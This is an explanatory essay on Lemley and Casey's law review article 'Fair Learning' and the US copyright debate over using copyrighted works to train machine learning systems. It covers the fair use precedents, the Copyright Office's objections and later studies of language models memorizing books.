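# "Fair Learning": Lemley and Casey's argument that training machine learning systems on copyrighted works is fair use

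## The article and the copyright law it started from

*Fair Learning* (2021) is a law review article by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey about using copyrighted works to train machine learning systems, which are programs that derive their own rules from examples. Lemley and Casey argue that US copyright law should generally let developers copy books, photographs, songs and other works for this purpose without the owners' permission, under the fair use defence, which excuses some unlicensed copying. They think the defence should cover copying done to reach the facts, ideas and patterns in a work, a principle they call "fair learning".

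Lemley is a professor at Stanford Law School and, when the article appeared, was also a partner in the law firm Durie Tangri. Casey was a fellow at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research, which may explain why the article mentions self-driving cars so often. They posted a draft on SSRN, an online repository of research papers, on 14 February 2020 and revised it that September. The *Texas Law Review* published the final version in March 2021 (volume 99, page 743), before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The article opens with MuseNet, an OpenAI program that produces new music, but most of its examples are systems that recognise things, such as road signs, faces and spoken words.

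### Why training raises a copyright question

A person can read a library book without copying it, and copyright gives the author no control over reading as such. But a machine learning system can learn from a photograph only after someone has stored a copy in the training set, the collection of examples the system learns from. Making copies is one of the exclusive rights the Copyright Act gives to owners.

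Almost every item in a training set has a copyright owner. Copyright protects an original work as soon as someone records it, without registration or notice, and lasts until seventy years after the author's death. The law requires very little originality. Lemley and Casey remark that hardly anyone could get through a day without creating several protected works, since emails, selfies and doodles can all qualify. Copyright doesn't protect bare facts, but a collection of facts can have its own copyright if somebody selected or arranged them with a little originality, so even a system trained only on past share prices may be using a protected work.

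A developer can infringe even if the copies never leave its computers. Lawyers use the term intermediate copying for copying a work during a process whose final product need not contain it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (1992) that such copying can infringe regardless of the end product, because the statute does not distinguish between stages of copying. Good faith is no defense because liability is strict. A developer who pays for access to a photo database still infringes if the seller lacked the rights to some of the pictures.

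The owner of a registered work can claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, whatever the actual loss, so the theoretical maximum for a training set with a million registered works is $150 billion. Lemley and Casey thought it hopeless to clear the rights in advance, because most photographs carry no information about who owns them and no organisation then licensed works in bulk for training, as ASCAP and BMI do for music. Japan had recently passed a statute that exempts machine learning from copyright claims. The United States had no such statute, so developers there had to rely on fair use.

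### Fair use and the line between expression and ideas

Judges have excused some unauthorised copying for nearly three hundred years, and Congress wrote the doctrine into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976. The section tells courts to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Fiction and art usually get more protection here than factual writing.
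3. How much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

The defendant has to prove fair use, and courts weigh the factors together, case by case. Since the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, about a rap parody of a pop song, the first factor has depended largely on whether a use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original. The more transformative the use, the less other factors, such as commercial motive, count against it. The fourth factor also tends to decide cases, and in 1985 the Supreme Court called it the single most important element of fair use.

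Fair use excuses the copying of protected material. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act separately limits what copyright protects. Copyright covers expression, meaning the author's particular words, images, sounds or arrangement, but anyone may use a work's ideas, facts and functions. Someone who reads a history of a war, for example, may retell the same events in new words. Lemley and Casey call this limit perhaps the central doctrine in all of copyright law, and they cite Supreme Court decisions that treat it as necessary for copyright to be constitutional.

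The rule works for human readers because they can learn the facts in a book without copying its wording. A developer who wants a machine to learn the same facts has to copy the wording. Existing doctrines limit or deny protection in some cases, for instance when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, but they are of little use to that developer because many of the works in a training set are ordinary photographs, songs and stories with full protection.

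### Cases that favoured copying by machines

Sega v. Accolade is the oldest precedent Lemley and Casey relied on and the closest to their own argument. Accolade, an independent game developer, wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console without a licence from Sega. Its engineers bought a console and three Sega game cartridges, converted the machine code on the cartridges into human-readable source code, printed it out and compared the three programs to find out what the console required. They wrote their findings in a manual of functional descriptions, then used the manual to make their own games. By Accolade's account, the only Sega code in those games was a header of 20 to 25 bytes, in programs of at least 500,000 bytes.

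The Ninth Circuit found this to be fair use. It reasoned that Accolade had copied for "a legitimate, essentially non-exploitative purpose", to learn the requirements for compatibility, which copyright does not protect. Although Accolade's games competed with Sega's, the judges distinguished copying that takes over the market for a particular work from copying that only helps the copier enter the market for works of that type. They also counted the additional games on sale as a public benefit.

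Lemley and Casey read *Sega* as approving any copying that serves only as a means of reaching ideas, facts or functions. But the holding covers only cases where disassembling the code is the sole way to reach the unprotected elements and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting them. The court also relied on the fact that people cannot read object code, whereas they can find the method in an accounting textbook by reading it. Novels and photographs are like the textbook, since only a machine has to copy them to reach what is in them. The court had no occasion to decide whether a machine's need to copy counts.

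In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), the same court considered an image search engine. Arriba's program downloaded full-size pictures from websites, including thirty-five by the photographer Leslie Kelly, made small low-resolution thumbnails from them and deleted the full-size copies from its server. The court held that the thumbnails were transformative, even though Arriba had added nothing to the pictures, because they helped people find things on the internet, whereas Kelly meant his photographs to give viewers an aesthetic experience. The creative nature of the photographs weighed slightly in Kelly's favour. Copying whole images favoured neither side, since users could hardly recognise a picture from a fragment. The market factor favoured Arriba because a thumbnail loses clarity when enlarged and so cannot replace the original. The court did not decide whether Arriba could also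 display the full-size pictures.

In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the Fourth Circuit held that iParadigms, the company behind the Turnitin plagiarism checker, made fair use of student papers when it copied them in full to compare them with other writing. The court reasoned that the copies had a wholly different function from the papers themselves. Lemley and Casey note that such companies used the material to improve their software as well as to run it, which makes the case somewhat closer to training than *Kelly* is.

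The largest victories came in two suits by the Authors Guild over Google's scanning of more than twenty million library books. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, decided both. The first, in 2014, was against HathiTrust, which the participating libraries formed to pool their scans. Its search tool listed the books that contained a given word but displayed none of their text. In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015) the court approved Google's own tool, which also showed up to three "snippets" for each search term, each about an eighth of a page. Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, and it turned snippets off for dictionaries and cookbooks, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted. Two of Google's lawyers came from Durie Tangri, Lemley's firm.

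Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had given courts the idea of transformative use, wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in Authors Guild v. Google. He found the purpose of the search function highly transformative because it supplied information about the books, and an author has no exclusive right to supply information about her own work. The court also described, with evident approval, the statistical research that the scans made possible, including research with a Google tool that charts how often a phrase appears in print over the centuries. Word frequencies and patterns of syntax are close to what a language system extracts from its training set. But the copying was justified because readers learned something about the originals that they could not otherwise have found out, whereas people learn nothing about the photographs used to train a self-driving car's vision system by using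 the car.

### Cases that pointed the other way

TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and built a searchable transcript, mainly from the captions. Clients paid about $500 a month to search the transcript and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News sued over nineteen broadcasts, and in *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018) the Second Circuit held that the clip-watching service was not fair use. Two of the three judges thought the service modestly transformative because it let clients find the relevant minutes in a month of television; the third doubted that it was even modestly transformative. But the clips gave clients practically everything they wanted from Fox's programmes, and TVEyes paid Fox no licence fee.

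Lemley and Casey describe Fox News v. TVEyes as rejecting a service that analysed television news and made it searchable, and they suggest in a note that TVEyes's copying of Fox's entire output contributed to the result. The opinion gives little support for this. Fox did not contest the search function on appeal, and the Second Circuit expressly declined to rule on it. The judges also assessed the third fair use factor, the amount used, by what TVEyes showed its clients, so the size of its internal database did not count. A system that trains on news broadcasts and never shows them to anyone is in a much better position than TVEyes was.

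The court's treatment of the fourth factor gave developers more reason to worry. The judges reasoned that TVEyes's commercial success proved customers would pay well for this kind of access, so a market existed and TVEyes had taken revenue from it that belonged to Fox. Copyright owners could make the same argument about any profitable use of a training set. The opinion does limit this argument. An owner cannot demand a licence for a use that would not otherwise infringe, and only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop count. How much these limits protect a developer depends on how readily a judge finds that a market is likely to develop.

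In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a federal trial court in New York ruled against a service that monitored online news and sent excerpts to its subscribers. Lemley and Casey believed that courts could distinguish both cases from training because the customers had received sizeable portions of the originals, but they were not sure that courts would.

### From searching to learning

Even the favourable precedents mostly concerned older technology. Lemley and Casey use the term "text data mining" for search engines and similar tools that follow rules engineers have written in advance, such as how to index pages or find a word and return a list of results. In machine learning, engineers supply examples and the system arrives at its own rules by trial and error. To learn to tell cats from dogs, for example, it guesses and adjusts after each success or failure. In radiology, the older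 tools could catalogue the world's images and make them searchable, while a trained system can make a diagnosis from them. Some mining tools need a copy only for a moment, but developers of machine learning systems generally keep a training set so that they can test successive versions of the software against it.

Lemley and Casey concede in a footnote that the two categories overlap under a broad definition of mining. A court would probably care more about what the copying produces. Accolade's copying led to new games and Google's to a searchable library, but training may produce no new work, only a car that brakes at the right moment. This could help the defendant, since no reader receives a substitute for the original. But Lemley and Casey saw that a plaintiff could use the same fact to argue that the company is just another consumer of photographs and books. If it makes a profitable product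 from them and gives the public no new work or information, it should pay for them as other consumers do.

Lemley and Casey expected the argument against fair use to appeal to a dislike of free riding that, in their view, judges often feel but seldom spell out. Developers copy entire works, unaltered and usually for profit, which would reinforce that dislike. A rich AI company is also an obvious customer for licences. But the argument from lost licence fees is circular, as Lemley had pointed out in earlier work, because the use is unfair if it costs the owner a fee, and the owner has lost a fee only if the use is unfair. Lemley and Casey feared that judges would settle the question according to their sympathies.

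In 2020 those sympathies did not favor technology companies. The firm Clearview AI had gathered more than three billion photographs from the internet for a face recognition service that it licensed to the police, and Tim Wu, a prominent copyright professor, called for a class-action copyright suit against it. Journalists and artists had begun to worry about programs that could imitate their work. Surveillance and bias have no direct bearing on the four factors, but Lemley and Casey thought they might deprive a defendant such as Google or Amazon of the benefit of the doubt. The doctrine was also unsettled. The Supreme Court had just heard *Google v. Oracle*, its first case on transformative use since 1994, and had not yet ruled.

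Lemley and Casey thought developers might lose in court, though they did not predict it. With damages of up to $150,000 for each work, even a moderate chance of losing could deter a developer. Google had been willing to risk the company on fair use, but Lemley and Casey doubted that many others would.

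## The argument, step by step

Developers who fear a ruinous lawsuit need more than favourable cases about search engines, so Lemley and Casey looked for reasons that would apply to training itself. Three of their four reasons concern what society loses if copyright owners can refuse to let their works be used, and the other concerns what copyright gives them the right to control.

### Four reasons to permit training

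Systems trained on broad data make fewer mistakes. *Fair Learning* gives the examples of a car that stops at a stop sign at night in the rain, an airport scanner that correctly identifies women of colour, and dictation software that writes down what the speaker said. If developers could use only the works they managed to license, their training sets would be smaller and skewed, because they would lack works whose owners refused or could not be found. Lemley and Casey also hope that developers will open their training sets to outside scrutiny. Their argument supports this less, since publishing a collection of whole books lets people read them, which is a different act from copying them to train a machine.

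The next reason is that there are too many owners to negotiate with individually. Even at one hour per photograph, tracing the owners of a million photographs and agreeing terms with them would take about five hundred working years. Giving owners a right to refuse would therefore either stop the training without getting anyone paid or leave the field to companies such as Google and Facebook, which already hold enormous collections gathered for other purposes. This reason depends on licensing being impractical, and Lemley and Casey allow that organisations might eventually arise to license works for training.

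Lemley and Casey take their argument about bias from Levendowski (2018), *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*. Her main example is word2vec, a Google tool from 2013 that represents the meaning of a word by the words that appear near it. Google trained it on news articles. Three years later, researchers from Boston University and Microsoft found that it completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Google had licences from several news agencies, which an outside researcher would have had little chance of getting, and it released the tool without the articles. As a result, outsiders could neither look for the source of the bias nor add other writing to offset it.

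Levendowski argues that developers without Google's money fall back on material that is free and legally safe, even if it is slanted. Wikipedia is an obvious choice, and in a 2011 survey only 8.5% of its editors were women. Fair use would let developers fill the gaps with other works or dilute a slanted source in a larger collection. She concedes that copyrighted works have biases too. Word2vec, for example, learned stereotypes from professional journalism. Wider access lets a developer correct a bias only if someone notices it and cares enough to fix it.

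Lemley and Casey also cite two databases of face photographs, one built by IBM and the other called MegaFace. Engineers collected millions of photographs for each, partly to make face recognition more accurate for small racial groups, and the press condemned both projects. But the photographers had released the pictures under Creative Commons licences, which are standard public permissions for reuse, and Lemley and Casey themselves say the licences allowed the bulk collection. The examples therefore show why developers want more varied data, but not that copyright prevents them from collecting it.

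The remaining reason, which Lemley and Casey call "perhaps the strongest argument for fair use", is that machine learning systems often copy works for the facts in them, which copyright doesn't protect. A person who photographs a stop sign owns the copyright in choices such as framing and lighting, but not in the sign's shape, colour or location. A company building a self-driving car copies her picture because it shows a stop sign, so the picture's artistic quality doesn't matter. Mapping software likewise needs the names and directions of roads, not the mapmaker's choice of colours. Benjamin Sobel, a copyright scholar who was much more worried about machine learning than Lemley and Casey were, accepted this point for face recognition. He wrote in a comment filed with the US Patent and Trademark Office that such software uses copyrighted works only to analyse non-expressive information in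 them.

Lemley and Casey have good reason to rank this argument above the others. An owner can answer the appeals to safety and fairness by pointing out that useful businesses still pay for their materials, as a carmaker pays for steel even if its brakes save lives. But if the stop-sign argument is right, the owner has no claim to what the company is using. Lemley and Casey contrast copyright with patents. A patent owner controls every use of an invention, while a copyright owner controls only certain acts, such as copying, distribution and public performance. Copyright doesn't restrict reading or watching, and a machine would be just as free to learn from a work if it didn't have to copy it first.

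### The rule and the four factors

"Fair Learning" proposes that a use be presumed fair under the first fair use factor if the developer's purpose is "to access, learn, and use the unprotectable parts of the work", and not to obtain or incorporate the protected parts. If the photographer of a stop sign sued a car company for training on the photo, this presumption would favor the company as long as it used the photo only to learn what stop signs look like.

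Under the first factor, a court would ask why the company copied the picture. If it did so to teach software to recognise signs, the presumption favours the company, even though it copied for profit and did not alter the picture. The photographer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the company wanted the picture for her artistry.

The second factor might help her a little under ordinary law if the photograph is a work of art. Lemley and Casey would not let that decide the case, because they think systems should be able to learn from fiction as well as fact. Courts also use this factor to protect unpublished works, so authors can decide when to publish, but a company that trains on a picture doesn't publish it.

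The company copied the whole picture, which normally counts against a defendant under the third factor. Lemley and Casey would also discount this, because a machine learns by processing entire works. Judge Leval's reasoning in the Google case gave them some support, since he put more weight on how much Google showed the public than on how much it had copied.

Lemley and Casey argue that the fourth factor, the effect on the market, should outweigh the first only if the use "directly interferes with the plaintiff's core market". The photographer sells prints and magazine rights, and a car is not a substitute for a print. Lemley and Casey don't define a core market, but they reason that people do not take photographs in the hope of selling them to AI developers. Some people now might. If this photographer makes her living by shooting road signs for car companies, a court could well decide that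 training is her core market. She would then have a claim that a tourist who photographed the same sign would not.

The rule has another limit, which appears only in a footnote. The rule excuses copying a work but may not give developers a right to obtain it, so they will often still have to buy a copy.

### Lost licence fees and the damages

The photographer's best reply is that the company should have paid her for the right to train. This argument from lost fees is circular, because a court that counts the unpaid fee as harm has already assumed that the company needed her permission, which is the question it has to decide. Leval noted in 1990 that the owner loses some royalty in every fair use. If that loss were enough to show harm, every defendant would lose on the fourth factor, even a critic who quotes a novel to attack it.

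Lemley and Casey cite *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a case about concert posters reproduced in a history of the Grateful Dead. The Second Circuit held that a copyright owner cannot prevent fair uses by starting to sell licences for them. Lemley and Casey also consider a way to avoid the circularity, proposed by the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg. The statute refers to the "value" of a work as well as its market, so in her view a use can be unfair even if it does not interfere with an established market. They reply that this may be circular too, because a work is worth more if developers have to pay to train on it.

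Because the argument from lost fees is circular, a lost fee cannot settle whether training is fair. The circularity does not prove that training is fair either, so a court must still decide on other grounds whether the market for training belongs to the copyright owner. The Second Circuit usually avoids the circularity by counting only markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, which requires a forecast. Lemley and Casey return to the purpose of the copying, so their fourth factor depends heavily on their first.

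The point matters so much to Lemley and Casey because the potential damages are so large. Licensing a million works at five dollars each would cost $5 million. The maximum award of $150,000 a work would total $150 billion, thirty thousand times as much. The Copyright Act reserves that maximum for wilful infringement, and a developer who reasonably relied on fair use might owe far less. But the ordinary range starts at $750 a work, or $750 million for the same training set, which is still enough to bankrupt most companies. The threat is greatest for systems that train on books and songs, because most of those works are registered, unlike most private snapshots.

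Courts could also protect developers by limiting what owners can win. Lemley had argued elsewhere that an owner who complains of lost licence fees should give up any claim to an injunction, since her complaint implies that she would have accepted payment. He and Philip Weiser had also proposed reforming damages where copying is automated. Lemley and Casey point out that judges can already refuse injunctions, but only Congress can change the damages. Limiting remedies in these ways could still leave owners with some payment for the training, whereas fair learning gives them none.

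### Copying a competitor's training set

The rule does not cover a company that copies a rival's whole training set. The selection and arrangement of such a collection can have their own copyright, and copying the whole collection normally copies them too, so the purpose no longer favours the copier. The market harm is also direct, because the collection's value lies in its use for training. The copier also doesn't need to find millions of owners, since one seller can license the whole collection.

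The limits of the exception are unclear. Lemley and Casey concede in a footnote that a rival who wants as many faces as possible, regardless of how they were chosen, is arguably not after the protected part. A collection that includes everything in its field, in no creative order, has no copyright of its own to infringe. A huge, indiscriminate database may therefore get little or no protection, even if it cost more to assemble than a carefully chosen one, which is protected from rivals who value its selection. Lemley and Casey also suggest that, where public health or safety is at stake, the law might force companies to license their databases to competitors on reasonable terms.

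### Machines, audiences and purposes

Other scholars had already explained why courts were lenient towards copying by computers. Grimmelmann (2016), in *Copyright for Literate Robots*, observed that courts closely scrutinized copying for human readers but readily excused copying for machines. Lemley and Casey say that his approach turns on who does the copying. That is a little unfair, because Grimmelmann was describing this difference and had doubts about it. The court in the Turnitin case had stressed that no employee read the student essays. He thought this should be irrelevant, because if checking for plagiarism is a fair purpose, it shouldn't matter whether computers or staff do it. He also discussed law firms that copied scientific articles to send to the Patent Office. People made and used those copies, but courts still excused them because the lawyers needed the articles as evidence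 of what was already known.

Matthew Sag, another law professor, proposed a test based on the audience. Authors Alliance's *Why Fair Use Supports Non-Expressive Uses* (2024) credits him with the term "non-expressive use", which means copying that does not communicate a work's expression to anyone who might read or enjoy it. Sag recounts in *Non-Expressive Use* that he and his colleagues presented the idea to the courts in briefs for the HathiTrust and Google cases. He argues that an author's market consists of the people who receive her expression, so a copy that no one sees takes nothing from that market.

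All these approaches give the same answer for the stop-sign photograph, but they give different answers in other cases. A company that copies songs to teach a system what makes them appealing is using their expression, so the presumption of fair learning does not apply, even though a machine does the listening and no audience hears the copies. Fair learning may protect a chemist who photocopies an article to get a table of results, even though she reads the author's sentences. Lemley and Casey argue that training is fair because its value comes from the part of the work that belongs to the public, not because a machine is involved or the copies stay hidden.

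### Learning by people

The rule should therefore protect people too. The chemist's situation arose in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), where the Second Circuit held that Texaco's research scientists infringed when they photocopied journal articles for their files or to take into the laboratory. Lemley and Casey think the case is a plausible candidate for fair learning. The scientists wanted the graphs and data in the *Journal of Catalysis*, not its prose, and they could lawfully have written the results down by hand.

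This example is difficult for the argument because nearly everyone who reads the *Journal of Catalysis* reads it for the facts, and its publisher sells to research scientists. If their purpose makes the copying presumptively fair, the publisher has to rely on the exception to protect its core market. The exception could then easily cover most of the copying the rule is meant to allow here. Lemley and Casey do not work through this conflict.

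Lemley and Casey's argument is stronger when the copied text is the law itself. Governments often adopt private technical standards, such as building codes, as binding rules. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not claim copyright in the official annotations to its statutes, but it left the status of private standards open. Lemley and Casey argue that copying even all of a mandatory standard should be fair use for any purpose except commercial sale, because people read such texts to find out what they must do. (Lemley had consulted for Public.Resource.Org, the defendant in the Georgia case.) The exception for commercial sale is odd, since they don't count a commercial purpose against the developer of a self-driving car.

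News footage is the clearest example of the problem. Often only one person films a historic event, as with the assassination of President Kennedy or the beating of Reginald Denny in the 1992 Los Angeles riots. Viewers want to see what happened, and they can see it only from the angle that person chose. Most courts have rejected fair use when news organisations showed such videos, and Lemley and Casey think those courts were wrong. Here too, the defendants were among the most likely buyers, so it is hard to say that the owner's core market was unharmed.

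Lemley and Casey would go further and recognise "fair functioning". Someone who performs a copyrighted sequence of yoga poses to exercise, or copies code to make two programs work together, wants to use the work for what it does. They argue that this aim should count towards fair use just as a wish to learn facts does, even if the user makes nothing new. They think courts have come to focus too much on whether a use is transformative, and point out that recording a television programme at home and copying for a classroom can be fair without transforming anything.

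### Does the rule follow?

Lemley and Casey start from the premise that nobody owns facts and conclude that copying expression to reach those facts is permitted. The conclusion doesn't follow from that premise alone, since a student's freedom to learn the facts in a textbook doesn't entitle her to photocopy it. They therefore add the premise that if people cannot separate the facts from the wording, whoever controls the wording also controls the facts, and copyright is not supposed to give anyone that control.

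This is a good reason to excuse copying when there is no other way to get the facts, which is how the Ninth Circuit limited its holding in *Sega*. But the proposed rule has no such limit. Texaco's scientists had another way to get the facts, and Lemley and Casey call the photocopying a convenience. Stop signs are an awkward example for the same reason. A car company can take its own pictures, and no photographer controls what a stop sign looks like. To show that it needs other people's pictures, the company has to argue that it could never take enough itself or license enough from others. Those are the arguments about breadth and licensing again, so the strongest reason depends on the weaker ones more than it first appears to. The premise fits the only film of an assassination much better, and it also fits modern language, since most writing from the past century is under copyright.

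The rule also requires a court to separate the developer's purpose from the means. The purpose has to be the developer's because, as Lemley and Casey admit, machines don't want anything. A photograph taken at dusk reflects an artistic choice, but it also contains information the car company needs about how a sign looks at dusk. The information is still separable from the artistic choice, because any other picture of the sign taken at dusk would serve. A court could turn this into a general test by asking whether a different work containing the same facts would have done equally well. Companies can describe their purposes in flattering terms, and such a test would help a judge check those descriptions.

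Near the end of the article, Lemley and Casey suggest a broader principle. A system that learns to recognise a particular artist's paintings uses the protected parts of her work. They would arguably excuse this too, because the system puts what it learns to a practical use and its developer doesn't care whether the paintings are expressive. But their earlier argument, that training is fair because its value comes from the part of a work that belongs to the public, doesn't cover a system whose value comes from the part that belongs to the artist. Sag's argument would cover it, since nobody uses the copies to enjoy the paintings.

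The parts of a work that copyright protects are hardest to separate from the parts it doesn't when the work is text. Lemley and Casey say that a system for generating ordinary sentences uses people's writing to learn how words follow one another. Across millions of texts, those patterns amount to grammar and usage, which nobody owns, but the order of the words in a single novel is most of what the novelist owns.

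## Generative systems and the main objections

Lemley and Casey accept that their argument weakens when a system learns from expression to produce more of it. The developer of a program like MuseNet wants the melodies and harmonies in its training set, and the songs it generates may compete with those it was trained on. *Fair Learning* calls fair use a "closer" question for such systems and says only that their training might still be fair.

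### Ariana Grande, parody and Taylor Swift

As a fallback, "Fair Learning" proposes judging what goes into a system separately from what comes out. People learn music by singing songs and literature by reciting poems. Lemley and Casey suggest that a machine should perhaps be just as free to learn what makes an Ariana Grande song sound like hers, even though that means studying her expression. A court would then look at what the system does with what it has learned.

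Lemley and Casey see no concern with a program that recognises songs like Ariana Grande's in order to catch people who infringe her copyrights, because it releases no music. They think a parody generator should get the same protection as a human parodist. By 2020, the record industry had had songs by one such program, "Weird A.I. Yancovic", taken down. But a system built to write new pop songs in the style of Taylor Swift seemed to them "more substitutive than transformative", as did a program that translates an entire copyrighted book.

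Nobody owns a style, so a new song in Swift's style infringes only if it comes too close to a particular song. In music, it is hard to say how close is too close. Lemley and Casey cite the judgment against "Blurred Lines" for resembling a Marvin Gaye song, and a suit against Swift over the six words "players gonna play, haters gonna hate", which the Ninth Circuit allowed to proceed. But they also cite a 2020 ruling in favour of Led Zeppelin. If a generated song does infringe, they think fair use is unlikely to excuse it.

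Another scholar, Gillotte, had argued that imitations do little harm because fans want the real artist. Lemley and Casey replied in a footnote that imitations could still take sales from lesser-known artists, whose customers care about the sound and not the name. This comes close to the later theory of market dilution. Lemley put it differently in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote with computer scientists at Stanford. They say that market harm must come from infringement and not merely from competition by a work that doesn't infringe.

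Separating input from output fits badly with the article's own rule, which depends on why the developer copied the songs. The developer of the Swift program copied them to make more songs like them. If training counts as a separate act whose purpose is just to learn, the analysis leaves out that reason. Lemley and Casey don't fully commit to the separation, since they also say that a system's final use of what it learns may matter to several of the four factors.

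The Supreme Court made the separation harder to defend in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had reworked a photographer's portrait of Prince, and the Court held that the first fair use factor favoured the photographer because a magazine used Warhol's version for much the same purpose as the photograph. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office interprets the decision as requiring courts to consider the ultimate goal of the copying. On that reading, a court cannot decide whether building a training set is transformative without knowing what the model is for.

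### Whether language models use expression

AI companies told the Copyright Office, much as Lemley and Casey had argued, that language models don't use works for their expression. Anthropic said it used works to analyse statistical relationships between words and concepts, and that this was unrelated to the works' expressive purpose.

The U.S. Copyright Office calls this argument mistaken. Training examples can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). A model trained on texts that long absorbs how writers choose and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which the Office calls "the essence of linguistic expression". The Office also points to what developers choose to copy. The paper on the Pile, a widely used training set, calls books invaluable for coherent storytelling. Developers of image systems could use footage from street cameras but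 often prefer stock photographs, because attractive training images lead to attractive output.

Sobel identified this problem in 2017 in *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis*. Henderson and colleagues cite him for the view that courts may deny fair use to a product, its output and perhaps even the model if the output resembles the training works or sells in the same market. They warn developers that fair use "is not guaranteed" for generative systems.

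The best reply came from the law professors Samuelson, Sag and Sprigman, who told the Office that models derive abstractions and associations that copyright doesn't cover, and use them to make something new. No novelist owns what a million novels have in common, such as the way dialogue breaks up a scene, even though every example of it is somebody's expression. A model could therefore learn from expression without taking any one author's. This is a good argument for training, but "Fair Learning" makes a slightly different one. Its presumption depends on what the developer wanted from the works, and the compilers of the Pile wanted books for their storytelling.

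Other defenders of training relied on need. Meta argued that a model needs masses of content to extract facts about language, and that nobody could license so much content work by work. IBM pointed to the scientific and economic benefits. Such a defence can succeed even if models use expression. The Association of American Publishers answered that no single book is necessary, since a developer can always substitute another. But a developer who can replace any one book still needs millions of them.

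The Office rejects the "non-expressive" label but still expects that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative. It places particular uses along a spectrum. Research and closed tasks such as content moderation are at the favourable end, and training an image model further on a popular animated series so that it can draw the characters is at the other. A model that produces new sound recordings for the same listeners as the originals is "at best, modestly transformative", while one that removes distortion from recordings has a better claim to being transformative.

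The article's examples fall in much the same order on this spectrum. The Grande detector resembles content moderation, the Office makes an exception for parody, and the Swift program makes recordings for the same listeners. Lemley and Casey barely considered a harder case, in which a single model corrects grammar, answers questions about history and also writes songs. Its developer has several purposes, and the article doesn't say which should count. The Office would look at the restrictions the developer puts on output. If they reliably prevent the system from reproducing copyrighted passages, or from writing expressive works at all, its training is more likely to be transformative.

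### The comparison with human learning

Lemley and Casey end their article by saying that robots and humans should each be entitled to learn from a work "in the way they naturally learn". The U.S. Copyright Office cites the article and calls the analogy between human and machine learning faulty, because fair use doesn't excuse everything people do to learn. A student can't copy all the books in the library to educate herself; she has to buy or borrow them. Sobel had made the same point in 2017, when he wrote that nobody can defeat an infringement claim merely by showing that he learned from what he copied.

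This is an accurate account of the law, but Lemley and Casey knew the law and wanted to change it. The example of the student will not persuade readers who agree with them about Texaco's photocopying, and readers who think Texaco's scientists should have paid have no reason to excuse copying by a machine.

The Office's other reason is that machines can do things people cannot. People keep imperfect impressions of what they read, coloured by their own memories and personalities, whereas developers make perfect copies that a model can analyse almost instantly. The model can then produce new material at a speed and scale no person could match. The Office quotes Robert Brauneis, a law professor, who argues that this training "transcends the human limitations that underlie the structure of the exclusive rights". On this view, copyright could leave reading and remembering unrestricted partly because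 no reader could produce new work on that scale.

A defender of training can answer that speed and scale matter because of their effect on the market, which courts already weigh under the fourth factor. That seems right to me as a matter of doctrine, but if the market effect decides the case, the analogy between training and study no longer matters.

Lemley now treats the comparison with some caution. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) warn readers not to take the word "learns" too literally, because a language model isn't a human brain. Henderson and colleagues had argued earlier that if the same standard applies to people and machines, developers must build systems whose output would count as fair use had a person produced it. In their example, a voice assistant that reads a whole Dr. Seuss book to children at bedtime would probably fail that test,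 while one that stopped after a couple of paragraphs would be closer to Google Books.

### Memorization

Lemley later became more confident about generative systems than he and Casey had been in 2021. In *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, Lemley (2024) wrote that copyright law "correctly permits" the training of models like ChatGPT, and cited "Fair Learning" in support without repeating its caveat that such cases were closer. (He disclosed that he was representing Stability AI, which makes image generators.) He thought liability for output that resembles a particular work was "somewhat harder", but expected such output to be rare, because generative AI creates new works rather than copying old ones. The essay is mostly about how a user now supplies an idea in a prompt and the system supplies most of the expression, which is the part copyright traditionally rewards.

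Researchers can test whether such output is rare. A language model produces text one token at a time, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how probable each next token is. Memorization occurs when these probabilities strongly favour the exact sequence in a training work. The Copyright Office cites a test of Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given the first word, the model assigned "green" a probability of 20%, but it assigned each later word in the sentence a probability above 90%.

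In 2023 Henderson and colleagues tested a range of models on random passages from books, the openings of bestsellers and Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* Most of the output contained little verbatim text, but ChatGPT and one other model reproduced the Dr. Seuss book in full. ChatGPT also reproduced the first three pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* before it began to paraphrase, and GPT-4 reproduced three and a half chapters. The researchers thought models were less likely to reproduce whole novels, but suspected the risk would grow as models improved.

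It did grow, at least for some books. Cooper, Lemley and seven colleagues studied models that anyone can download, including Llama 3.1 70B. Given a short passage from the opening of the same Harry Potter novel, Llama generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. Lemley and Cooper report a match of 99.2%, with most of the differences in formatting or between British and American spelling. From the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the model produced hundreds of pages almost word for word. When the researchers tried Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, with prompts of various lengths, the model wrote a different story each time, although it supplied the names of characters that the prompt had not mentioned.

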